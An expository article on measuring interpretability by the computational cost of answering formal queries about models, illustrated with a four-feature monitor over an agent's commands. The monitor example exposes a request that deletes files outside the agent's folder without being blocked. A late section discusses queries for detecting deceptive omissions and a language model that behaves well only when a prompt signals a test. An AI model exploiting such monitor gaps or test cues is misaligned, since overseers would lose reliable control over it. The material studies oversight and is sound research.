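# Interpretability as the Computational Tractability of Safety Queries

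## Interpretability measured by the cost of answering questions

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. A model here is any procedure, usually fitted to data, that turns an input into an output, such as a spam filter, a credit-scoring formula, or a large neural network. Practitioners routinely rank models by interpretability. They consider short decision trees and weighted sums of a few factors interpretable, and deep neural networks hardly interpretable at all. The ranking matters for safety because whoever approves a model wants to know what it can do on untested inputs.

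The ranking does not rest on an agreed definition of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls research on interpretable AI ill-posed partly for this reason, and cites Murphy's 2023 claim that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) observes that most of the literature defines interpretability informally. Many authors hold that it depends on the user and the task. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and some use the two words interchangeably.

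A claim like "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks" is hard to prove or refute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes making such claims precise by comparing how much computation it takes to answer questions about each kind of model. Its opening example is a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept and reject papers. An author whose paper the system rejects asks why. The editor might name the smallest revision that would have got the paper accepted. Or the editor might name features that guaranteed rejection whatever else the paper contained, such as a length of more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points. The editor might also answer that the system accepts only one in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal.

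Each of these answers responds to a *query*, a precisely stated question about a model, with a yes or no, a number or an object as its answer. For some kinds of model, an algorithm can compute the answer quickly, while for others no known algorithm finishes in reasonable time on every case. Under the proposal, the less computation a query takes, the more interpretable the kind of model is for that query. This replaces a question about human understanding with one about algorithms, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that the result is the right notion of interpretability. Other researchers have since adopted the approach. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extended it from single decisions to a model's overall logic, *Hard to Explain* (2024) studied how the computation required depends on the distribution of inputs, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive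 Models Explained* (2025) applied it to further kinds of model.

### A monitor with four features

Suppose a software agent may run commands on a company's computers, and a monitor inspects each request before the command runs. The monitor looks at four yes/no features and gives each the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Feature $x_1$ is the use of administrator rights, $x_2$ the deletion of files, $x_3$ access to anything outside the agent's own folder, and $x_4$ a network connection. The monitor blocks the request when

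$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \geq 3$$

and allows it otherwise. Four binary features give $2^4 = 16$ possible inputs, few enough to go through by hand. Only two things matter for the score: whether $x_1$ is present, and how many of the other three features are.

| How many of $x_2, x_3, x_4$ are present | Number of combinations | Score when $x_1 = 0$ | Score when $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, allow | 2, allow |
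| 1 | 3 | 1, allow | 3, block |
| 2 | 3 | 2, allow | 4, block |
| 3 | 1 | 3, block | 5, block |

The monitor blocks $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$ of the 8 inputs with administrator rights. Of the 8 without them, it blocks only the one with all three other features, so it blocks 8 of the 16 inputs in total.

Now suppose the company has declared that the agent must never delete files outside its own folder. The matching query is whether the monitor allows any request with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$. This is a *safety query*, a query whose answer bears on whether the model can behave in a way that somebody has declared unsafe. Four inputs $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ have $x_2 = x_3 = 1$: $(0,1,1,0)$ with a score of 2, $(0,1,1,1)$ with 3, $(1,1,1,0)$ with 4 and $(1,1,1,1)$ with 5. The answer is yes, because the monitor allows $(0,1,1,0)$. An agent can therefore delete files outside its folder as long as it needs neither administrator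 rights nor the network. The rule fits on one line and every feature in it counts towards blocking, yet a person could read it several times without noticing that it allows this request.

Listing the inputs found the gap here, and this method will always work for four features, but each additional feature doubles the number of inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a 60-digit binary number can exceed the age of the universe in seconds, and a 250-digit one can exceed its age in Planck times, a unit of about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds. A monitor with 400 features has $2^{400}$ inputs, a number with 121 decimal digits. Fixing two of the features, as the safety query does, only divides that by four. Recent progress on search algorithms does not help at this size. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted a long-standing assumption about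 how slow such searches must be, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

The query may still be easy to answer without listing. In the monitor's rule, each feature adds to the score independently of the rest, so the lowest-scoring request with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ has every other feature set to whichever value makes the score smaller. That request has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_4 = 0$, and its score of 2 is below 3, so it slips through. With 400 features, the same procedure takes 398 small decisions and one sum. The shortcut depends entirely on the form of the rule, and a different kind of model might not have one.

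### Three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues define a model as a function from $\{0,1\}^n$ to $\{0,1\}$, which takes $n$ binary features and gives one binary output. For the monitor, an output of 1 means "block". A *model class* contains all models of one kind, and the paper concentrates on kinds that people usually place at the extremes of the interpretability ranking.

A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time. Each internal node names a feature and has two outgoing branches, for the values 0 and 1. Each leaf gives an output, and no feature appears twice on a path from the root to a leaf. The monitor can be written as a tree with seven internal nodes and eight leaves. The root tests $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 1, the tree tests $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ in turn and blocks at the first 1. If $x_1$ is 0, it tests the same features in the same order and allows at the first 0. Barceló and colleagues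 prove most of their results for a slightly more general form, the *free binary decision diagram* (FBDD), in which branches may merge. Both sides of the monitor's tree end in the same test of $x_4$, so an FBDD can share that node and needs only six internal nodes.

A *perceptron*, the standard example of a linear model, has a weight for each feature, collected in a vector $w$, and a number $b$ called the bias. It outputs 1 exactly when $\langle w, x \rangle + b \geq 0$, where $\langle w, x \rangle$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The monitor as first stated is a perceptron with $w = (2,1,1,1)$ and $b = -3$.

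A *ReLU network*, which Barceló and colleagues call a multilayer perceptron or MLP, stacks such sums in layers. Each layer takes the outputs $h^{(i-1)}$ of the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds biases and applies a simple function to every result:

$$h^{(i)} = f^{(i)}\left(h^{(i-1)} W^{(i)} + b^{(i)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)} = x.$$

In every layer except the last, the function is $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer outputs 1 if its sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron is the special case with no hidden layers. The monitor can also be written as a network with one hidden unit, $h = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2)$, and an output of 1 when $h - 1 \geq 0$. All three forms compute the same function and block the same eight inputs, but each gives an algorithm a different structure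 to use.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory the best algorithm for each one needs. A *problem* here is an infinite family of questions, such as "given a ReLU network and a request, does the network block the request?" The usual measure is the worst case, the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of a given length.

A problem is in *polynomial time*, or P, if some algorithm solves it within a number of steps proportional to $n^d$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $d$ is a fixed number. For example, running a perceptron on one request is in P because it takes one multiplication and one addition per feature. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as their standard for feasibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and exponential growth, such as $2^n$, is traditionally a sign that a problem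 is infeasible. A query is *tractable* on a model class if an algorithm answers it in time polynomial in the size of the model and the query.

*NP* contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this ReLU network allow any request with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$?" is in NP because one such request proves a "yes", and a computer can check it by running the network once. Finding such a request may be harder. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare this with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds.

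A question is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is "Does this network block every request with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$?" A single such request that gets through proves the answer is "no", but a "yes" answer is a claim about all such requests, and there is no known form of short proof for it that works for every network. Most guarantees that a safety engineer would want have this form.

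The class $\Sigma_2^p$ ("sigma two p") lies a step higher. It contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. An example is the question of whether a request that the network blocks has three features whose values alone guarantee that it is blocked, whatever the other features are. A proposed set of three features is not easy to check, because checking it means confirming that no setting of the other features would let the request through, which is itself a coNP question.

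The complexity class for counting problems is *#P* ("sharp P"), which includes the question "How many requests does this network block?" The count also tells us whether the network blocks any requests at all, so counting is at least as hard as answering that yes/no question.

Complexity theorists compare two problems using a *reduction*, a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. Barceló and colleagues give one from logical formulas to ReLU networks. A unit that computes $\mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$ acts as NOT on binary inputs. For AND on $m$ inputs, a unit adds them up, subtracts $m - 1$ and applies relu, which gives 1 only if every input is 1. The formula "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" becomes $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + \mathrm{relu}(1 - x_2) - 1)$. Since a network can compute any formula this way, a fast method for deciding whether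 a network ever outputs 1 would also decide whether a formula can ever be true, which is the *satisfiability* problem, or SAT.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete, and counting the assignments that make a formula true is #P-complete. So a polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

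Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in all of mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Complexity theorists also expect $\Sigma_2^p$ to be strictly harder than NP, and #P to be harder still.

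These classes describe how the computation needed grows with the length of the whole input. Sometimes one number in the input, called a *parameter*, is small in practice, and it helps to know whether the problem is hard only when that number is large. For example, the *vertex cover* problem is to find $k$ nodes that touch every edge in a graph, which is a network of nodes joined by edges. At least one end of each edge must be chosen, so an algorithm can pick an untouched edge, try each end, and repeat this at most $k$ times. This takes about $2^k$ attempts, each in polynomial time. For $k = 10$ that is 1,024 attempts, however large the graph. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the input size, where $f$ may be any computable function of $k$ alone.

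*Clique* is the problem of finding $k$ nodes that all have edges to one another. The Computational Complexity post gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends, and notes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten. Clique is complete for the class *W[1]*, whose role in parameterized complexity is roughly that of NP for ordinary problems. A W[1]-hard problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT and W[1] are the same class, which few expect. Vertex cover and clique are both NP-complete, so the coarser classes do not distinguish them.

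### The definition

For a query $Q$ and a model class $C$, write $Q(C)$ for the problem of answering $Q$ on models from $C$. Barceló and colleagues define a class $C_1$ as *strictly more c-interpretable* than a class $C_2$ with respect to $Q$ when there are complexity classes $K_1$ and $K_2$ for which

1. $Q(C_1)$ is in $K_1$,
2. $Q(C_2)$ is hard for $K_2$, and
3. $K_1 \subsetneq K_2$.

The term is short for "interpretable in terms of complexity". The symbol $\subsetneq$ means that every problem in $K_1$ is solvable within $K_2$, but the complete problems of $K_2$ are not solvable within $K_1$. For example, $K_1$ and $K_2$ could be P and NP, or NP and $\Sigma_2^p$.

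The monitor's safety query can be used to compare two classes of models. In general form, the query is whether a model allows any input with given values for some of the features. For perceptrons, setting every free feature to its score-lowering value answers the query in polynomial time, which meets the first condition with $K_1$ = P. For ReLU networks, any formula can be turned into a network that allows an input exactly when the formula is true. With no features fixed, the query is then whether the formula is satisfiable, so it is NP-hard, and the second condition holds with $K_2$ = NP. Perceptrons are therefore strictly more c-interpretable than ReLU networks for this query if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The third condition must be strict because, if $K_1$ and $K_2$ could be equal, any class with an NP-complete query would count as strictly more c-interpretable than itself.

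The definition ranks classes of models but cannot rank a single model, because complexity theory measures how the computation a problem requires grows over an infinite family of inputs. For the four-feature monitor, there are only $3^4 = 81$ ways to fix some features and leave the others free (each feature is fixed at 0, fixed at 1, or free), so a table of 81 answers covers every such query. The table for 400 features would be absurdly large but still finite, and a single model has no growth to measure. So a hardness result for ReLU networks does not make every ReLU network hard to question. The monitor written with one hidden unit belongs to the hard class, but it is as easy to examine as it was before.

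The ranking also applies to only one query at a time and can reverse for another. Barceló and colleagues found one query on which perceptrons are strictly more c-interpretable than FBDDs and another on which the order is the opposite, so "more interpretable" has no meaning under the definition unless a query is named. Running time is also measured relative to the size of the model. A decision tree that computes whether an odd number of 400 features are present must test all 400 on every path, which gives it $2^{400}$ leaves, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of that tree is impractical.

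Later papers often replace the comparison with a threshold. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* summarizes this approach as calling a model interpretable if an algorithm can compute an explanation efficiently, and uninterpretable if the computation is intractable. A threshold is more convenient for someone who has to approve a network, because knowing that trees would take less computation to query is little help to them. It still describes the worst case over a whole class of models. *Hard to Explain* states explicitly that the computation required depends on the type of model and the form of explanation requested.

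## Turning a safety question into a formal query

The monitor's safety query was easy to state because the company had phrased its rule in terms of features that the monitor reads. Most safety questions start out vaguer. No algorithm can take "Can we trust this monitor?" as input, so the question has no computational complexity. Before anyone can ask how much computation an answer requires, they have to settle whether the question concerns one request or every request, what sort of answer they want, and which requests matter.

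### Scope and form

Let $M(x)$ be the monitor's output on a request $x$, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". A *local* query concerns the model's behaviour on one input, such as why the monitor blocked a particular request, while a *global* query concerns its behaviour on all inputs. Someone investigating an incident mostly needs local queries, but deciding whether to install the monitor requires global ones, because the damage may come from a request that hasn't arrived yet.

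The simplest global query asks whether an unsafe input exists. For the rule against deleting files outside the agent's folder, it is

$$\exists x\,(x_2 = 1 \wedge x_3 = 1 \wedge M(x) = 0),$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and $\wedge$ means "and". The answer is yes, because of $(0,1,1,0)$. The guarantee that the company wants is the opposite statement,

$$\forall x\,\bigl((x_2 = 1 \wedge x_3 = 1) \rightarrow M(x) = 1\bigr),$$

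which reads "for every request, if it deletes files outside the folder, then the monitor blocks it". Deciding whether every input in a stated set gives an output in a stated safe set is *verification*. An algorithm for either formula also answers the other, with yes and no swapped.

For the local forms, take the request $e = (1,1,1,0)$, in which an agent with administrator rights deletes files outside its folder without using the network. Its score is 4, so the monitor blocks it. One thing to ask is how little would have to change for the monitor to allow it:

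$$\min\,\{\,d(e,x) : M(x) \neq M(e)\,\},$$

where $d(e,x)$ is the number of features on which $e$ and $x$ differ. The answer is 1, since the same command without administrator rights is $(0,1,1,0)$. This query goes by the name *minimum change required*, and for a safety engineer it measures how close a blocked request lies to an allowed one. Complexity theorists usually turn it into a yes/no question by adding a number $k$ and asking whether $k$ changes are enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, also list the opposite query, the *maximum change allowed*, which looks for the most distant input with the same output. For $e$ that is $(1,0,0,1)$. It differs from $e$ in three features out of four, and the monitor still blocks it.

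Another local query asks which features settle the output. A set $S$ of features is a *sufficient reason* for $e$ if

$$\forall z\,\bigl(z \text{ agrees with } e \text{ on } S \rightarrow M(z) = M(e)\bigr).$$

Administrator rights and deletion are a sufficient reason, as are administrator rights and access outside the folder, because each pair scores 3. Deletion and outside access are not, because they score only 2 if the other features are absent. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features that can change the output if their values are allowed to change, but could not if any feature were removed from the set. For $e$ there are two, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The pair counts even though it is larger, because changing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ leaves the score at 3. "Smallest" can mean either that no feature can be dropped or that no other set has fewer features, so a query has to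 specify which.

The last form of query, *counting completions*, counts the inputs that agree with some fixed feature values and receive a given output. With $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ there are four completions, and the monitor allows one of them. It therefore allows a quarter of such requests only if all four completions are equally likely. If agents rarely have administrator rights and rarely use the network, the one it allows may be the most common of the four.

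### Which inputs count

These formulas range over all 16 requests, but some requests may never occur. Suppose the operating system stops any agent without administrator rights from reaching outside its own folder. Then no request has both $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, which leaves 12 requests. The answer to the safety query is now no, because every remaining request with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ has administrator rights and scores at least 4. Access outside the folder is also now a sufficient reason by itself for blocking $e$, since it implies administrator rights. The monitor has not changed, so the new guarantee depends on the operating system and fails if somebody misconfigures the folder permissions.

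In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz write such restrictions into the query with a second model $\pi$, which outputs 1 on the inputs that count as in-distribution. The condition for a sufficient reason becomes

$$\forall z\,\bigl((z \text{ agrees with } e \text{ on } S \wedge \pi(z) = 1) \rightarrow M(z) = M(e)\bigr).$$

In the monitor example, $\pi$ is the simple rule $x_1 - x_3 \geq 0$, but in practice $\pi$ is often much more complicated than the model under examination. The paper's example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Fixing a few pixels might guarantee the output "0" on every image of a digit but not on pictures of cats. To exclude pictures of cats, $\pi$ has to recognize digits in general, which may take a deep neural network.

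The query's complexity then also depends on $\pi$. Amir, Bassan and Katz prove that, under mild conditions, an in-distribution query is at least as hard as the same query about the detector $\pi$. The proof uses a trivial classifier that recognizes only one input and puts the difficult function in the detector. With a ReLU network as the detector, the complexity of the queries changes as follows.

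| Query | Decision diagram (FBDD), all inputs | FBDD, in-distribution | Perceptron, all inputs | Perceptron, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do $k$ changes suffice to alter the output? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions alter the output? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

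Finding the smallest in-distribution change can be hard even with a simple detector. It is NP-complete when the model and the detector are both perceptrons. The model can accept only inputs whose weighted sum of features is at least $T$, and the detector only those whose sum is at most $T$. An input that both accept has a sum of exactly $T$, and finding one is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. If the model and the detector are both decision trees, they can be combined into one tree of polynomial size by attaching a copy of the detector's tree to every leaf of the model's tree and dropping any test that a path has already made. The query is tractable on the combined tree.

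*Hard to Explain* also acknowledges that a detector only approximates the intended set of inputs. The direction of the error matters for safety. A detector that admits too much produces false alarms about inputs that never occur, but one that admits too little leaves some intended inputs out of the guarantee, and the query's result will not show that they are missing.

A test set is the most common way of restricting the domain, and Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured how far it can mislead. The question was which parts of an image a fixed classifier needs. Simas divided small images of handwritten digits into 16 blocks, rounded each block to one of four brightness levels, and trained a decision tree with 121 leaves, which classified 76.7% of the held-out images correctly. A set $I$ of blocks is enough over a domain $D$ if

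$$\forall s, t \in D\,\bigl(s \text{ agrees with } t \text{ on } I \rightarrow M(s) = M(t)\bigr).$$

This condition is global, whereas a sufficient reason explains only one prediction. On the 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough, but over all $4^{16}$ combinations (about 4.3 billion), the classifier needed 15. Only one of the five blocks that seemed unnecessary on the held-out inputs was unnecessary over all combinations. For each of the other four, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

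Comparing pairs of the tree's leaves is enough to establish this for the whole domain, without going through all 4.3 billion inputs. Each leaf covers a box of allowed values and gives one prediction. If two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on every retained block, then some pair of inputs looks the same after the deletion but needs different outputs. For an arbitrary logical circuit, however, checking even one deletion is coNP-complete.

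Missing combinations can also leave several equally good answers. If the monitor's log contained only $(0,1,0,0)$, which it allowed, and $(1,1,1,0)$, which it blocked, then either $x_1$ or $x_3$ would predict its decisions perfectly. Adding $(0,1,1,0)$, which it allowed, rules out $x_3$. Simas concedes that some of the 4.3 billion digit inputs do not look like plausible handwriting. The figure of 15 is right for a system that accepts any correctly formatted input, including any system an adversary can reach.

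### Query languages

Each query so far has its own formula and would need its own algorithm and analysis. Query languages such as SQL solved a similar problem for databases by letting a user describe the answer wanted and leaving the system to work out how to compute it. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposed a query language called *FOIL* (first-order interpretability logic) for models with binary features.

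The variables in FOIL stand for *partial instances*, which may leave features open. The symbol $\bot$ marks an open feature, so $u = (\bot,1,1,\bot)$ represents every request that deletes files outside the folder. The language has two basic predicates. $\mathrm{Pos}(x)$ holds if $x$ has no open features and the model outputs 1 on it. $x \subseteq y$ holds if $y$ agrees with $x$ on every feature that $x$ specifies. A query combines these with "and", "or", "not", $\exists$ and $\forall$. The paper's opening example asks whether a bank's model would ever lend to a married person without children:

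$$\exists x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Pos}(x) \wedge (\bot,\bot,\bot,\bot,0,1,\bot) \subseteq x\bigr).$$

The monitor's safety query looks for an output of 0, so a natural first attempt is $\exists x\,(u \subseteq x \wedge \neg\mathrm{Pos}(x))$, where $\neg$ means "not". This formula is true of every possible monitor, including one that blocks everything. The partial instance $u$ itself satisfies it, because $u \subseteq u$ and $\mathrm{Pos}$ is false for anything with open features. The query has to require a complete request, which FOIL can express as $\mathrm{Full}(x) = \forall y\,(x \subseteq y \rightarrow x = y)$. The corrected version is

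$$\exists x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Full}(x) \wedge u \subseteq x \wedge \neg\mathrm{Pos}(x)\bigr).$$

As before, $(0,1,1,0)$ makes it true. FOIL can also express sufficient reasons and queries about whether a model is biased. A model is biased in this sense if two inputs that differ only in protected features, such as marital status, receive different outputs.

How hard a FOIL query is depends on the model class and on how the query uses $\exists$ and $\forall$. For ReLU networks, even a query with one quantifier can be hard. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux point out in *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection* that $\exists x\,\mathrm{Pos}(x)$ is the satisfiability problem. Arenas and colleagues show that queries using only $\exists$ or only $\forall$ are tractable on decision trees and on *ordered binary decision diagrams* (OBDDs), in which every path tests the features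 in the same order. Mixing the two quantifiers can make a query NP-hard on both classes. Their example is the query of whether a partial instance has a completion with output 1 that no single change would flip. For the monitor and $u$ the answer is yes, since $(1,1,1,1)$ scores 5 and no single change lowers the score by more than 2.

Every FOIL query is tractable on OBDDs that test all features on every path and have a bounded number of nodes per feature. A broad fragment of the language, including the definition of a minimal sufficient reason, is tractable on perceptrons. Arenas and colleagues also built a prototype for queries that use one kind of quantifier. On trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, it took 0.2 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds.

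In 2026, Arenas and colleagues proved that no FOIL formula defines a sufficient reason with the fewest features, even for decision trees, because FOIL cannot compare sizes. For the request $(1,1,1,1)$, the set $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$ is a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, but $\{x_1,x_2\}$ is a smaller one, and FOIL has no general way to express this difference. The proof uses a tree that outputs 1 if all the features in either of two blocks are 1. When the blocks are large enough, a formula of fixed length cannot distinguish blocks of equal size from blocks whose sizes differ by one.

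The other limit is that FOIL queries can be hard to evaluate. NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ begin an infinite sequence of classes, the *polynomial hierarchy*, in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". For every level, some FOIL query on decision trees is at least as hard as any problem in that level. The replacement language, ExplAIner, restricts how quantifiers combine and adds a predicate for comparing numbers of specified features. A fixed ExplAIner query on a decision tree then needs only a fixed number of calls to a *SAT solver*, a program for the satisfiability problem.

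FOIL handles only binary features, while most neural networks take real numbers. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2025), in *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, compare two languages for that setting. Their *black-box* language is ordinary logic over the real numbers with a symbol $F$ for the function that the network computes. It can express, for example, that the output stays within $\delta$ of $F(a)$ for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $a$:

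$$\forall x\,\bigl(d(x,a) < \varepsilon \rightarrow |F(x) - F(a)| < \delta\bigr).$$

The *white-box* language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a weighted graph. Its variables range over neurons, and it can add up weights and values, much as SQL can total a column. A user can ask which neurons could be removed without noticeably changing the output on a given input. For example, the monitor, written as a network, has one hidden unit $h$ and blocks a request when $h - 1 \geq 0$. On $(0,1,1,0)$ the unit outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing. On $(1,1,1,0)$ it outputs 2 and the monitor blocks the request, but would allow it if the unit were removed.

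The white-box language, FO(SUM), cannot quantify over real numbers, but it can still express some questions about all inputs. Grohe and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of inputs, it can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic. FO(SUM) queries take polynomial time.

Both numbers have to be fixed in advance. If the depth can vary, FO(SUM) cannot express any query that depends only on the network's function, except queries that have the same answer for every network. Adding a long chain of neurons that merely pass a value along leaves the function unchanged but makes the network too deep for a fixed formula to trace. According to *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026), deciding whether a network of any depth ever gives a nonzero output is also NP-complete, even with a single input. Extending the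 result to any number of inputs is an open question. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026), by the same group, adds recursion so that queries can evaluate networks of any depth. It leaves transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work.

### Questions about language models

Mathematically, a language model can be treated like the monitor. Its vocabulary and maximum input length are finite, so it has finitely many inputs, and with the random choices fixed each input gives one output. "Can any prompt in the set $D$ make the model write a command that deletes files outside its folder?" becomes

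$$\exists x\,(x \in D \wedge M(x) \in U),$$

where $U$ is the set of outputs that contain such a command. This is a proper query as long as a program can decide what belongs to $D$ and to $U$.

As it stands, the question "Is the model deceptive?" cannot be written as a formal query. On a common definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false. A formula can express whether a statement is false if someone has a record of the truth. But the listener's beliefs are not a property of $M$. Intention might be, but there is no agreed test for it that a formula could refer to.

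We can formalize only stand-ins for the safety question. Suppose the agent whose requests the monitor inspects is a language model that must describe each command in words. Let $C(x) = 1$ if the command deletes files and $D'(x) = 1$ if the description mentions a deletion. Then $\exists x\,(C(x) = 1 \wedge D'(x) = 0)$ is true if the agent ever leaves a deletion out of its description. This query also flags honest mistakes, and it misses a description that mentions the deletion in the middle of forty harmless steps, where no reader will notice it.

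Another stand-in compares the model's behaviour when the prompt indicates a test with its behaviour when it does not. This has the same form as FOIL's bias query, with "this is a test" as the protected feature. It detects a model that behaves well only under observation, if the model relies on the cue named in the query. A model that recognises tests by some other sign would pass, and so would one that misleads people equally in both conditions. Arenas and colleagues similarly warn that their definition of bias leaves out many other forms of unfairness. A trained detector could also replace the missing test for intention, but the query would then inherit the detector's errors.

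Choosing the domain $D$ causes at least as much trouble as choosing the definition. Over all possible prompts, the answer to "does the model ever state something false?" is yes for any model that will repeat a sentence on request. For the query to be informative, $D$ has to exclude requests for fiction, role play and quotation, while keeping every situation in which a false statement would mislead someone. No short formula separates these prompts, so in practice another model would have to, and it would need the same resources and have the same gaps as any in-distribution detector. Even a proof that the answer is no would cover only omitted deletions, or only one kind of test cue, on the prompts that this second model admits. Showing that a deceptive model would have been caught on those prompts requires a separate argument, which complexity theory cannot supply.

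## Which questions are easy for which kinds of model

A query that has been written down may still take too long to answer, depending on the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard four local queries are to answer for three model classes.

| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do $k$ changes suffice to alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
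| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions receive the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The results for FBDDs also hold for decision trees. The third row matters most to the company that has to approve the monitor, because the company's safety query is an example of the question in that row. Deletion and outside access are a sufficient reason for blocking $e = (1,1,1,0)$ exactly when the monitor blocks every request that has both.

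### One pass through a diagram

Most queries on an FBDD need only one pass from the leaves up to the root. To find the smallest change that alters the output on $e$, the algorithm gives each node $u$ a number $c(u)$, the fewest features of $e$ that have to change for a path from $u$ to reach the other output. A leaf with the other output gets 0, and a leaf with the same output gets $\infty$. Every other node tests some feature $x_i$ and leads to a node $u_0$ or $u_1$, depending on the value. It gets

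$$c(u) = \min\bigl([e_i = 1] + c(u_0),\ [e_i = 0] + c(u_1)\bigr),$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The branch that $e$ itself would take adds nothing, and the other branch adds one change.

The monitor's FBDD has six internal nodes. Here they are from the bottom up, with the root last.

| Node | Tests | If 0 | If 1 | Changes needed from $e$ | Share of inputs blocked |
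|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_4$ | allow | block | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $x_3$ | node 1 | block | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | $x_2$ | node 2 | block | 2 | 7/8 |
| 4 | $x_3$ | allow | node 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 | $x_2$ | allow | node 4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 6 | $x_1$ | node 5 | node 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The answer at the root is 1. Without administrator rights, the request goes to node 5, and from there the other values of $e$ already lead to "allow".

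The last column counts the blocked requests in the same way. A "block" leaf gets 1, an "allow" leaf gets 0, and every other node gets the average of its two branches. Averaging works because no feature appears twice on a path, so each test splits the inputs that reach it in half. The root gets 1/2, so the diagram blocks 8 of the 16 requests. To count only the completions of $x_2 = x_3 = 1$, the algorithm follows the 1-branch wherever the diagram tests either feature. The root then gets 3/4, so the diagram blocks three of the four completions.

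Checking a sufficient reason is even simpler. The algorithm deletes every branch that contradicts the fixed values and finds which leaves remain reachable. With $x_2 = x_3 = 1$, the path through nodes 6, 5, 4 and 1 still reaches "allow", so deletion and outside access are not a sufficient reason for blocking. The values along this path give the dangerous request $(0,1,1,0)$.

The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for decision trees. Barceló and colleagues prove this by reduction from the NP-complete problem of choosing $k$ nodes in a directed graph without cycles so that every other node has an arrow coming from a chosen one. They build a decision tree with one feature for each node. The tree tests the features one by one and outputs 1 if they are all 1. At the first 0, it outputs 1 only if some node with an arrow to that feature's node has the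 value 1. On the input where every feature is 1, a set of features guarantees the output exactly when the matching nodes solve the graph problem.

This result is surprising because people usually consider decision trees the most interpretable models, but the difficulty comes entirely from requiring the smallest reason. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a sufficient reason that needs all of its features takes only polynomial time on a tree. The algorithm starts with every feature and goes through them one at a time, dropping a feature if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. The order affects the result. For the request $(1,1,1,1)$, dropping $x_1$ first leaves $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$, while dropping $x_4$ and then $x_3$ leaves the smaller set $\{x_1,x_2\}$.

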